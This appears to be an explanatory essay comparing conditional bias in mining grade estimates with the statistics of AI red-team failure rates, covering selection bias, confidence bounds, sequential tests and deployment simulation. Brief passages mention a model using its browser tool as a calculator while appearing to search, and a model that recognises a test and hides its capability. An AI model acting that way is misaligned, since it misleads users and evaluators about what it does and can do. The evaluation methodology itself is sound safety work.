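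Practitioners disagree about which error to accept. McLennan and Deutsch describe one school, led by Krige, that rejects conditionally biased estimates and uses many samples for each block. The other school uses fewer samples so that its estimates vary as much as the real blocks do, in order to get the total tonnage and metal above the cut-off right. Nowak and Leuangthong, in *Conditional Bias in Kriging*, think the first school has been winning, partly because commercial software now reports the slope *b* for every block. They prefer the second approach for deposits where only high-grade ore is worth mining, especially early in a project, when the totals matter more than which blocks contain the ore.

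### Which way the tonnage is wrong

Whether an estimate overstates or understates tonnage depends on both the kind of error and the cut-off. Krige's table has enough data to work out which happens. Its figures fit two lognormal distributions with a mean of 4.9 dwt, in which the logarithm of the grade has a standard deviation of 0.43 for the true grades and 0.48 for the listed ones. These distributions reproduce his four percentages to within about half a point. Moving the logarithms of the listed grades a fifth of the way towards their mean, as in the correction above, reduces their standard deviation from 0.48 to about 0.385. The share of blocks above each cut-off is then as follows.

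| Cut-off (dwt/ton) | True grades (%) | Plain sample averages (%) | Corrected estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 | 90.4 | 86.9 | 93.4 |
| 4.90 | 41.5 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| 6.00 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 23.6 |
| 8.95 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 3.9 |

At low cut-offs, the plain averages understate the tonnage and the corrected estimates overstate it. At high cut-offs, both errors reverse. The reversal occurs at about 5.4 dwt for the plain averages and 5.3 dwt for the corrected estimates, both a little above the mean, according to the formula for the crossing of two lognormal distributions.

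Under the same model, about four in ten of the blocks that the plain averages place above the highest cut-off, 8.95 dwt, are truly below it. The error in the total is much smaller because other blocks that belong above the cut-off are listed below it.

In Clark's Cornish tin vein, the cut-off was well below the average grade, and just under 8.5 per cent of panel estimates fell below it. If sampling error made those estimates vary more than the true panel grades, the true share of waste panels was smaller.

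Statements about smoothing are therefore unreliable if they don't say where the cut-off is. In the table, smoothing overstates the tonnage only at the two lower cut-offs, and at 8.95 dwt it leaves out about a quarter of the blocks that are truly ore. Kentwell, in a note for the mining consultancy SRK, writes that when kriging smooths the estimates, grades at higher cut-offs are typically too low and tonnages too high. Smoothing does lower the average grade of the ore, but the rule for tonnage works for a cut-off that is well above zero and still below the crossing.

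Results from Nowak and Leuangthong also count against applying the rule to very high cut-offs. They simulated detailed grades for part of a gold deposit in British Columbia, with a mean of about 1.25 grams per tonne, and treated the simulation as the truth. They then estimated block grades from 156 simulated drill holes. When they used 24 to 64 samples per estimate to reduce conditional bias, the estimated metal at the higher cut-offs was as much as 70 to 80 per cent below the true amount. With only 4 to 12 samples, the shortfall was 50 to 60 per cent. With 281 holes, the shortfall fell to 30 to 50 per cent for the larger sample range and 20 to 30 per cent for the smaller one. At cut-offs up to the mean, the choice of method made no appreciable difference to the estimated metal.

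Metal is tonnage multiplied by grade, and the estimated ore must have a grade above the cut-off. If the estimated tonnage were too high while the estimated metal was 70 to 80 per cent too low, the true ore would have to average more than three times the cut-off grade. It is much more likely that the smoothed estimates missed most of the tonnage.

A mine can avoid choosing between the two errors by counting each block as its probability of being above the cut-off, rather than as wholly ore or wholly waste. A block with a sampled grade of exactly 8.95 dwt in Krige's data has a corrected estimate of about 8.1, so a count of corrected estimates above 8.95 leaves it out. But under the lognormal model, its true grade has a 27 per cent chance of being above 8.95. Adding up these chances over all the blocks gives the expected number above the cut-off.

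McLennan and Deutsch calculated these chances by simulation. They generated 100 possible versions of their deposit, all consistent with the samples, averaged each into blocks and recorded how often each block came out above the cut-off. One block was above a cut-off of 0.5 in every version and had a true grade of 2.70. Another was above it in 28 per cent of versions and had a true grade of 0.29. When they grouped blocks by these percentages, the share truly above the cut-off matched the prediction in each group, at cut-offs below, at and above the mean.

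The test favoured the simulations because they used the same kind of statistical model that had generated the deposit, and McLennan and Deutsch acknowledge that such tests can make a method look unrealistically good. Their tonnage also assumes that the mine will select blocks perfectly when it digs. If the mine still has to rely on imperfect estimates then, it will send some waste to the mill and leave some ore behind, even if the forecast of how much ore the deposit contains was right.

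## Is a failure rate from a small red-team sample biased?

In a red-team test of a single model, the number of failures divided by the number of trials is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, however few the trials, provided they are a random draw from the population the tester wants to know about. But one small test can give a rate far from the true one, and bias appears once people select results by how they came out. Similarly, a mine's estimated grades can be right on average and still mislead anyone who uses them to choose blocks.

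### Why the sample rate is right on average

Score each trial 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. If the failure rate in the population is *p*, a trial drawn at random scores 1 with probability *p*, so its expected score is

1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = *p*.

The observed rate is the average of *n* such scores. Its expected value is *np*/*n*, which is *p* again.

The sample does not have to be large for the observed failure rate to be unbiased. If the true rate is 5 per cent, a one-trial test gives 100 per cent one time in 20 and 0 per cent otherwise, which averages 5 per cent. The trials do not have to be independent either, because correlation changes how much the results vary but not their average.

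Likewise, one rock chip from a random spot gives an unbiased, though very imprecise, estimate of a whole deposit's grade. The mining errors arose when geologists compared each of many separate grades with a cut-off.

### When trials are not a random draw

The proof assumes that the tester drew the trials from the right population, so someone has to define that population. Chouldechova and colleagues define it by a distribution over the attacker's goals, an exact criterion for success and limits on what the attacker may do. *New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes a model's performance on the questions in a benchmark from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A tester who runs every prompt in a fixed benchmark gets an unbiased failure rate for that benchmark, but the rate is unbiased for the wider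 universe only if the prompts are a fair sample of it.

Red-team prompts probably don't represent ordinary use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This isn't a flaw if the benchmarks are meant to represent attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so it is hard to check whether they do.

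Skilled human testers depart further from random sampling because they choose each prompt based on the last answer. If an expert sends a hundred prompts this way, Kaur counts them all as one trial. The fraction of prompts that succeed depends on how quickly the expert learns and when they give up.

A stopping rule can cause bias even when every prompt is random. Suppose a tester draws up to 100 random prompts, stops at the first failure, and reports one divided by the number of prompts used, or zero if there is no failure. For a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, the average reported rate is about 2.4 per cent, nearly five times the true rate. If the first failure comes on the tenth prompt, the tester reports 10 per cent and never collects the other 90 results, which would probably have lowered the rate.

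Some tests count a prompt as a failure if any of several attempts succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that this changes what is being estimated. A prompt that produces harmful output 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 392 attempts. They sampled 50 responses to each of 160 prompts from Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, and found at least one success for 83 per cent of the prompts. An earlier study had reported 31 per cent for the same model and prompts with one response each. The judges and sampling settings differed, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. Each figure can be a fair estimate of its own quantity, but a limit set for single responses does not apply to a rate that counts any success in 50.

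The judge is another source of bias. Suppose it catches a fraction *t* of the truly harmful responses and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected observed rate as

*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50 per cent, and the judge classifies about 80 per cent of each model's responses correctly. Because it makes different kinds of mistake on the two models, the expected rates are 46 and 60 per cent.

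False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If the true rate is 0.5 per cent and a judge catches 90 per cent of harmful responses but flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, the expected measured rate is 0.45 + 0.995, or about 1.4 per cent. More trials would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) provides evidence that judges differ this much in practice. The study applied eight evaluators from published red-teaming papers to the same 2,080 responses and got different success rates. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which of two models was more vulnerable, while human labels showed little difference between the models.

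### What a hundred trials can report

Now suppose that none of these problems arises. The prompts are random, the trials are independent and the judge is perfect. The model has a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and the tester runs 100 trials. The binomial distribution gives the chance of each result:

| Failures in 100 trials | Reported rate (%) | Share of tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60.6 |
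| 1 | 1 | 30.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.6 |
| 3 or more | 3 or more | 1.4 |

No test of 100 trials can give the true rate of 0.5 per cent, because that would require half a failure. About three in five tests give 0 per cent, which is 0.5 percentage points too low. The rest give at least 1 per cent and average 1.27 per cent, which is 0.77 points too high. Weighted by how often they happen, the two errors cancel exactly, as the proof requires.

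So the estimate is unbiased, yet most tests understate the rate and the rest report at least double. Running 200 trials would make it possible to report exactly 0.5 per cent, but only 37 per cent of tests would do so. (A result of zero still rules out high failure rates, and an upper bound can express how high.)

### A limit of 1 per cent

If the tester's limit is "at or below 1 per cent", a model with one failure in 100 passes, but if it is "below 1 per cent", only a model with no failures does. The chance of passing therefore depends heavily on the wording of the limit.

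| True failure rate (%) | Chance of passing if one failure is allowed (%) | Chance of passing if none is allowed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 | 61 |
| 1 | 74 | 37 |
| 2 | 40 | 13 |
| 3 | 19 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

Under the lenient rule, a model with twice the permitted failure rate passes 40 per cent of the time, and a model with half the permitted rate is rejected 9 per cent of the time. Under the strict rule, the worse model passes only 13 per cent of the time, but the better one is rejected 39 per cent of the time.

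Whether the rule says "below" or "at or below" 1 per cent matters only when the limit corresponds to a whole number of failures. With 150 trials, one failure is 0.67 per cent and two are 1.33 per cent, so both rules allow one failure. With 99 trials, one failure is 1.01 per cent, so both rules allow none. Under the "at or below" rule, a developer who ran 100 trials would pass a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent 40 per cent of the time, but one who ran 99 would pass it only 14 per cent of the time. The extra trial adds almost no information about the model, but it lowers the rate for a single failure from 1.01 per cent to exactly 1 per cent, which the rule allows.

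Factories have long dealt with the same problem when they accept or reject a batch of goods based on a sample. Engineers plot the chance of acceptance against the true share of defects on a graph called an operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes a plan that inspects 52 items and accepts the batch if no more than three are defective. A batch with 3 per cent defects has a 93 per cent chance of passing, one with 6 per cent has a 62 per cent chance and one with 9 per cent has a 30 per cent chance.

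More trials make such a curve steeper. If a tester runs 1,000 trials against the 1 per cent limit and allows ten failures, a model with a true failure rate of 2 per cent passes only about 1 per cent of the time, and a model at 0.5 per cent fails the test about 1 per cent of the time. But a model at 1.1 per cent still passes 46 per cent of the time.

No number of trials removes the uncertainty right at the limit, because a model just above 1 per cent has almost the same chance of passing as a model just below it. In 100 trials under the lenient rule, the model just above the limit wrongly passes 74 per cent of the time, and the model just below it wrongly fails 26 per cent of the time. The two percentages add up to 100 under any rule, so reducing one error increases the other.

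A small test strict enough to reject bad systems can also reject good ones, as Truett (2013) shows in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*. Suppose the military wants a system that fails no more than 10 per cent of the time and can run only 50 trials. If testers want less than a 10 per cent chance of accepting a system right at that limit, they can allow only one failure. A system that fails 5 per cent of the time would then pass only 28 per cent of the time. Truett proposes choosing two failure rates, one that should usually pass and a higher one that should usually fail, and accepting that results between them are uncertain. With rates of 10 and 20 per cent and about a 10 per cent risk of a wrong decision at each, a test needs 86 trials and can allow 12 failures.

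### The number of failures governs precision

The standard deviation of the observed rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), looks reassuringly small when failures are rare. With 100 trials it is 5 percentage points for a true rate of 50 per cent, but only 1 point for a true rate of 1 per cent. That single point, though, is as large as the rate itself. Dividing the standard deviation by *p* gives the relative standard error, which measures the typical error as a proportion of the truth:

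√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)).

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so the relative standard error is roughly 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of failures. A hundred trials at a true rate of 10 per cent, 1,000 at 1 per cent and 10,000 at 0.1 per cent all produce ten failures on average, with a relative standard error of 30 to 32 per cent. In the example with a true rate of 0.5 per cent and 100 trials, the expected number of failures is 0.5 and the relative standard error is 141 per cent.

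To find how many trials would bring the estimate within 10 per cent of the truth nine times in ten, note that a normally distributed result falls within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean 90 per cent of the time. Setting 1.645 times the relative standard error equal to 0.1 and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 271 × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

That is about 2,400 trials at a true rate of 10 per cent, about 27,000 at 1 per cent and about 270,000 at 0.1 per cent. In each of the last two cases, the tester has to collect around 270 failures.

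That is far more than the 500 or so samples Krige needed for the same precision with a block of gold ore. A single trial can only come out as 0 or 100 per cent, so at a failure rate of 1 per cent its standard deviation is almost ten times the rate. For Krige's single samples, the standard deviation was about 1.3 times the block's grade.

### How selection creates bias

Suppose many testers run 100 trials each on models with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, and each publishes a rate only after finding at least one failure. The published rates average 1.27 per cent. Each test is unbiased, but readers see only the two in five whose rates came out too high. For the same reason, blocks that a mine picks for their high estimates average a lower grade than estimated.

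The bias grows as failures become rarer. Among tests that find something, the average reported rate is

*p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*),

where the denominator is the chance of finding at least one failure. For a true rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 trials, this is 1.05 per cent, more than ten times the truth. Published rates from tests of this size can never average less than 1 per cent, because one failure is the least that gets a test published.

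A developer trying to pass a test has the opposite incentive. Suppose it has three versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 2 per cent, and tests them in turn on fresh random prompts until one passes the 1 per cent limit. Under the lenient rule, each version has a 0.597 probability of failing the test, so the probability that all three fail is 0.597³, or 0.21. The developer therefore has a 79 per cent chance of getting a pass, compared with 40 per cent for a single test. Under the strict rule, the chance rises from 13 to 35 per cent. Versions that pass under the lenient rule have an average reported rate of 0.67 per cent, a third of their true rate.

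These figures assume that the three results are independent. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so if the developer reused the prompts, the chance under the lenient rule would be between 40 and 79 per cent. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) study the same issue in public model rankings. They calculate that picking the best of 27 related versions inflates a result about as much as picking the best of 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the scores are correlated.

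The figure of 27 comes from Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), who found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. To see how much scores vary by chance, they entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between the two copies. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance could easily produce this gap, but a developer who published only the better score would have gained four places without improving the model. This case concerns popularity rather than safety, but choosing the best of several results has the same statistical effect in both.

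Testing several versions is a sensible way to find a better one when their true failure rates differ, but the winner's measured rate is still too low on average. The developer needs a fresh test of the winner to get an unbiased rate. How far a pass can be trusted also depends on the mix of good and bad versions tested. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) warns that when good candidates are rare, even a low rate of wrongful passes can leave the released set mostly bad. If 10 of 100 versions have a true rate of 0.5 per cent and the other 90 have a rate of 2 per cent, the lenient rule passes about 9 of the good ones and 36 of the bad, so four out of five versions that pass are over the limit.

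With regular updates, the same risk builds up more slowly. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers AI systems that analyse data and change over time. If every proposed version is slightly over the permitted error rate, the chance that at least one passes rises with the number of versions, even when each is checked at 99.5 per cent confidence. In the red-team example, if ten successive versions each had a true failure rate of 2 per cent, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one passed under the strict rule.

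Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) describes what drug regulators call "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory responds to a failed result only by testing the product again until it passes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects to this practice. According to its *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), a manufacturer must investigate every failed result and keep a written record, even if it rejects the batch, and should not blame laboratory error until an investigation has clearly established one.

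## How many trials show that a failure rate is below a limit?

A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent still has a 37 per cent chance of showing no failures in 100 random trials, so a test of that size with no failures does little to rule out that rate. Ruling it out with the usual 95 per cent confidence takes 299 trials without a failure. More trials are needed if any trial fails or if the limit is lower.

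### The rule of three

If trials are independent and the failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This chance falls as *p* rises. The upper bound is the rate at which it has fallen to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If n trials produce no failures, the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. For 100 trials, this is 3 per cent (the exact limit is 2.95 per cent). The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark has 24 prompts for each hazard category, so the exact limit for a category with no failures is 11.7 per cent.

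The same equation gives the number of failure-free trials needed for a chosen limit. It takes 59 to show that a rate is below 5 per cent, the limit xAI once used, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1 per cent, the threshold for MLCommons' top grade.

The rule is well known in medicine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it to 1975 in the medical literature and explains that drug regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. Engineers use the same reasoning when they certify a product that has passed every test. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), they can often run only a few tests because each one is so expensive.

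The 95 per cent describes the test. A model with a clean result may have a higher or lower chance than that of being below the limit, because its chance also depends on the mix of good and bad models tested.

### Exact bounds when some trials fail

The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the calculation to tests with failures. For *k* failures in *n* trials, the upper bound is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would occur only 5 per cent of the time. It is the value of *p* that solves

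Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ⁱ* = 0.05,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k* and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* trials fail. When *k* is zero, only one term is left and the equation is the one behind the rule of three.

Kaur applies the bound to AdvBench, which has 520 prompts. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174. One failure would raise it to 0.91 per cent.

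These are one-sided bounds, which suit a question about an upper limit. A two-sided 95 per cent interval allows a 2.5 per cent chance of error at each end, so its upper end for zero failures in 520 trials is 0.71 per cent. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculated two-sided intervals at 99 per cent confidence for repeated answers to a single prompt. With no harmful answers, the lower end of the interval is always zero, however many answers the tester collects. When the model's word choice was more random, it gave four harmful answers, and the interval jumped.

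Other formulas give slightly different bounds. *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for testing AI agents, uses the Wilson interval for most purposes and the Clopper-Pearson interval for formal guarantees. The one-sided Wilson bound for zero failures in 520 trials is 0.52 per cent. But a model with exactly that failure rate would have no failures in 520 trials 6.7 per cent of the time, which is more than the 5 per cent allowed at 95 per cent confidence.

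### What a strict test costs

A tester who wants to allow some failures can choose a larger test in advance. The acceptance number is the most failures a model can have and still pass. For a limit of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the binomial distribution gives the following plans.

| Acceptance number | Trials needed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% (%) | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.1% (%) |
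|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22 | 74 |
| 1 | 473 | 32 | 92 |
| 2 | 628 | 39 | 97 |
| 3 | 773 | 46 | 99 |

Under all four plans, a model with a 1 per cent failure rate has just under a 5 per cent chance of passing, but the plans differ in how likely better models are to pass. With 299 trials, a model with half the permitted failure rate fails the test nearly four times in five, and even a model with a tenth of the permitted rate fails about one time in four.

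To pass a model with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent nine times in ten, the tester would need to run about 2,550 trials and allow up to 17 failures. A developer who can run only a few hundred trials therefore needs a model with a failure rate far below the limit to have a similar chance of passing.

### How strongly a clean result favours the safer rate

Kaur measures the strength of a result by its likelihood ratio, which is the chance of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose 90 of 100 models have a failure rate of 1 per cent and the other ten have a rate of 0.1 per cent, so the odds that a model picked at random has the higher rate are nine to one. A result of no failures in 299 trials has a likelihood ratio of 0.067, which lowers those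 odds to 0.6 to one. Nearly four in ten of the models that pass therefore have the higher rate.

In most of her calculations, the acceptable failure rate is half the unsafe one. If the unsafe rate is *p*, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]*ⁿ*.

For 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, the ratio is 0.073, so a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. For an unsafe rate of 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 0.77, because both models' rates are so low that either would probably give a clean result. Someone who started with even odds would be only 56 per cent sure, after a clean result, that the model had the safer rate.

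The ratio required depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur calculates that the ratio must be 0.01 or less. That takes 915 trials without a failure for an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 for 0.1 per cent and 92,097 for 0.01 per cent.

Since the required number grows as the rate falls, any ceiling on the number of trials implies a lowest rate that a clean result can say much about. If *N* is the largest feasible number of trials and τ the required ratio, that rate is approximately

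−2 ln τ/*N*.

With 100,000 trials and a required ratio of 0.5, the rate is 0.0014 per cent, or about one in 72,000. Below that rate, a clean result cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of harm is this rare, but she concludes that if one is, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other evidence.

She also compares a clean result with a single failure. One failure in *n* trials has a likelihood ratio of

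2 × [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)]*ⁿ*⁻¹,

because a failure is twice as likely at the unsafe rate, while each of the other trials still counts slightly towards the safer one. The two results carry equal weight, in opposite directions, when *p* is about 0.693/*n*, which is 0.133 per cent for 520 prompts. Below this crossing rate, the failure is the stronger evidence. At 0.1 per cent, for example, it favours the unsafe rate by a factor of 1.5, while a clean result favours the safer rate by 1.3.

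Above the crossing rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence, and above 0.267 per cent even a single failure favours the safer rate. For example, in 520 trials a model at 1 per cent would produce about five failures and a model at 0.5 per cent between two and three, so one failure fits the lower rate better. This comparison concerns only those two rates. On whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, Kaur points out that a reproduced failure is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence either way.

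### Eight test suites

Kaur then checked eight widely used evaluation suites against these requirements. She took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the same failure rates for all of them, based on published estimates. The audit therefore shows what tests of these sizes could establish, and she warns against reading it as a ranking of quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful output. XSTest counts refusals of harmless prompts, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

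Seven of the eight suites are large enough for a clean result to show, at the 95 per cent standard, that a model's failure rate is below 1 per cent, but none is large enough to show that it is below 0.1 per cent. A model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time has a 73 per cent chance of a clean result on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, 59 per cent on AdvBench and 12 per cent on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts.

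The suites are worse for comparing two models. If one model fails 1 per cent of the time and another 0.5 per cent, the probability of detecting the difference ranges from 15 per cent with the smallest suite to 59 per cent with the largest. Raising that probability to 80 per cent would take about 3,700 prompts for each model. The comparison is harder because chance affects both results and the failure counts are small. A suite the size of AdvBench would produce only about five failures from one model and two or three from the other.

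Bukkapatnam and Karuturi (2026), in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the absence of a capability as a claim that the model's success rate is below a threshold, and they derive exact tests of that claim. They found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability had too little statistical power to test the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

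They also provide corrections for testing many capabilities at once. Suppose a tester checks eleven categories against a 1 per cent limit, with 299 trials each. If all eleven are exactly at the limit, the tester has a 43 per cent chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 per cent error among the categories, so each needs 537 trials without a failure. A developer who releases a model only if every category passes doesn't need the correction for that decision, because any category at the limit has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, which keeps the chance of a wrongful release below 5 per cent too.

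### Stopping early without cheating

A tester might plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, then extend the test to 473 trials with one allowed if a failure occurs, and to 628 with two allowed if there is a second. Each plan on its own gives a model with a failure rate of exactly 1 per cent a 5 per cent chance of passing. Applying all three in succession raises that chance to 9.3 per cent, because the model gets three opportunities to pass. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), which concerns tests of robots, warns that extending a fixed test in this way undermines its statistical guarantee.

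*CORE-RL* (2026) proposes Clopper-Pearson bounds for certifying AI control systems and suggests adding trials only while early results leave a chance of success. This advice has the same problem, so the bounds would have to account for the repeated checks.

The statistician Abraham Wald designed the sequential probability ratio test for checking results after every trial. The tester chooses an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one, updates the likelihood ratio with each result, and stops when the ratio is small enough to pass the model or large enough to reject it.

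For example, a test can compare failure rates of 1 and 0.1 per cent by dividing the likelihood of the results at the higher rate by their likelihood at the lower rate, and stop when this ratio reaches 1/20 or 20. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991, and each failure multiplies it by 10. A model with no failures passes after 332 trials. One failure delays a pass until trial 587, and the test rejects the model if a second failure occurs within the first 179 trials. The probability of passing a model that fails at the higher rate is at most 5 per cent, as is the probability of rejecting one that fails at the lower rate.

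A fixed test with the same error limits needs 628 trials. For a model with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, the sequential test needs about 420 on average, a third fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report average savings of up to 40 per cent when the capability is truly absent. An individual sequential test can still run longer than the fixed one. For example, a model with three well-spaced failures would need 1,098 trials to pass. The savings matter most where trials are expensive. *AgentAssay* puts the cost of one agent trial at 1 cent to 1 dollar.

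Another approach is to calculate a margin of error that remains valid whenever the tester stops. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the margin

√(ln(2 log₂(2*n*)/δ)/(2*n*)),

where δ is the permitted chance of error. The test ends when the observed rate plus the margin is at or below the limit, or the observed rate minus the margin is above it. This works without choosing an acceptable rate in advance, but it is very wasteful for rare failures. With a limit of 1 per cent and δ at 5 per cent, a model would need about 32,300 clean trials to pass. The margin depends only on the number of trials, so it takes no advantage of how little the results vary when failures are rare.

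Stopping once an estimate is precise enough does not by itself show that a failure rate is below a limit. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops when the range of plausible values is less than 5 percentage points wide. In nine trial settings, it would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of about 2,000 planned trials. A range that wide cannot settle whether a model's failure rate is below 1 per cent. When the measured rate falls below 1 per cent, the tool therefore requires a range less than 1 point wide. None of the nine settings had a rate low enough to trigger this stricter rule, which Pilditch tested separately.

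### Independent trials from the right conditions

All these calculations assume that one trial's result does not affect the chance of failure in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how large the error can be when that assumption is false. Their model has two parameters, the failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed by another. With a failure rate of 1 per cent and independent trials, the chance of 299 trials without a failure is 5 per cent. If half of all failures are followed by another, the chance rises to 22 per cent. If every trial repeats the result of the first, it is 99 per cent, however many trials are run.

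Salako and Zhao also consider a sceptical assessor who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that results are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence in the system rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that the judge is missing failures. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), finds that a few failures can therefore increase confidence, presumably because they show that the test can detect them.

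The trials also have to come from the conditions the tester cares about. Kaur notes that finding no failures on a set of test prompts puts no upper bound on the failure rate in real use unless something connects those prompts to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to make that connection at OpenAI. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply.

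The resulting forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the failure rates after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model used its browser tool as a calculator while appearing to search the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the gap seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real settings, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

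After the release, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.0004 per cent, but theirs is 0.00286 per cent. They assumed that their search would reliably notice a behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. To have a 99.5 per cent chance of occurring at least ten times, a behaviour must average about 20 cases in a sample of this size, and 20 in 700,000 is 0.00286 per cent.

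This sample was seven times as large as the ceiling in Kaur's example, so her boundary depends on the budget. The sample was still too small to catch the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

These bounds also do not cover attacks that the tester did not try. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. A Clopper-Pearson bound is compatible with that argument because it applies only to the test procedure used.

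### Getting more evidence from each trial

Kaur accepts that benchmarks need these assumptions, and proposes looking for procedures that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply. Suppose an expert team's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, that result is nine times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one (0.9/0.1). A benchmark comparing failure rates of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent would need about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide the same evidence. If two independent campaigns both fail, the combined result is 81 times as likely from an acceptable model.

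A campaign with a high success rate can still provide little evidence when it fails. If it also succeeds against 85 per cent of acceptable models, its failure favours the acceptable model by a factor of only 1.5, and five such failures provide less evidence than one from the sharper procedure. If it succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence.

These percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. The success rate against acceptable models is even harder to estimate, because testers must first know that a model is acceptable.

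The campaigns must also be independent, so each one has to start again with a different operator or random seed and use nothing from the previous attempt. The success rate on the reference model must also apply to the model under test. If that model recognises a test and hides what it can do, a failed campaign is weaker evidence of safety than the formula suggests.

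## What counts as one trial in a red-team test?

A red-team test can count single responses, prompts, conversations or whole campaigns as its trials, and the same model has a different failure rate for each. The closest equivalent in mining is support, the volume over which a geologist averages a grade. Changing the support changes how much the grades in a deposit vary but not their mean. Changing what counts as a trial can also change the mean, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless the tester says what one trial was.

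### Responses, prompts, conversations and campaigns

Suppose a tester samples five responses to each of ten prompts. One prompt produces five harmful responses, another produces one, and the other eight produce none. Six of the 50 responses are harmful, so the failure rate per response is 12 per cent. If a prompt counts as a failure when any of its responses is harmful, two of the ten prompts fail, and the rate is 20 per cent. If all five responses must be harmful, only one prompt fails, and the rate is 10 per cent.

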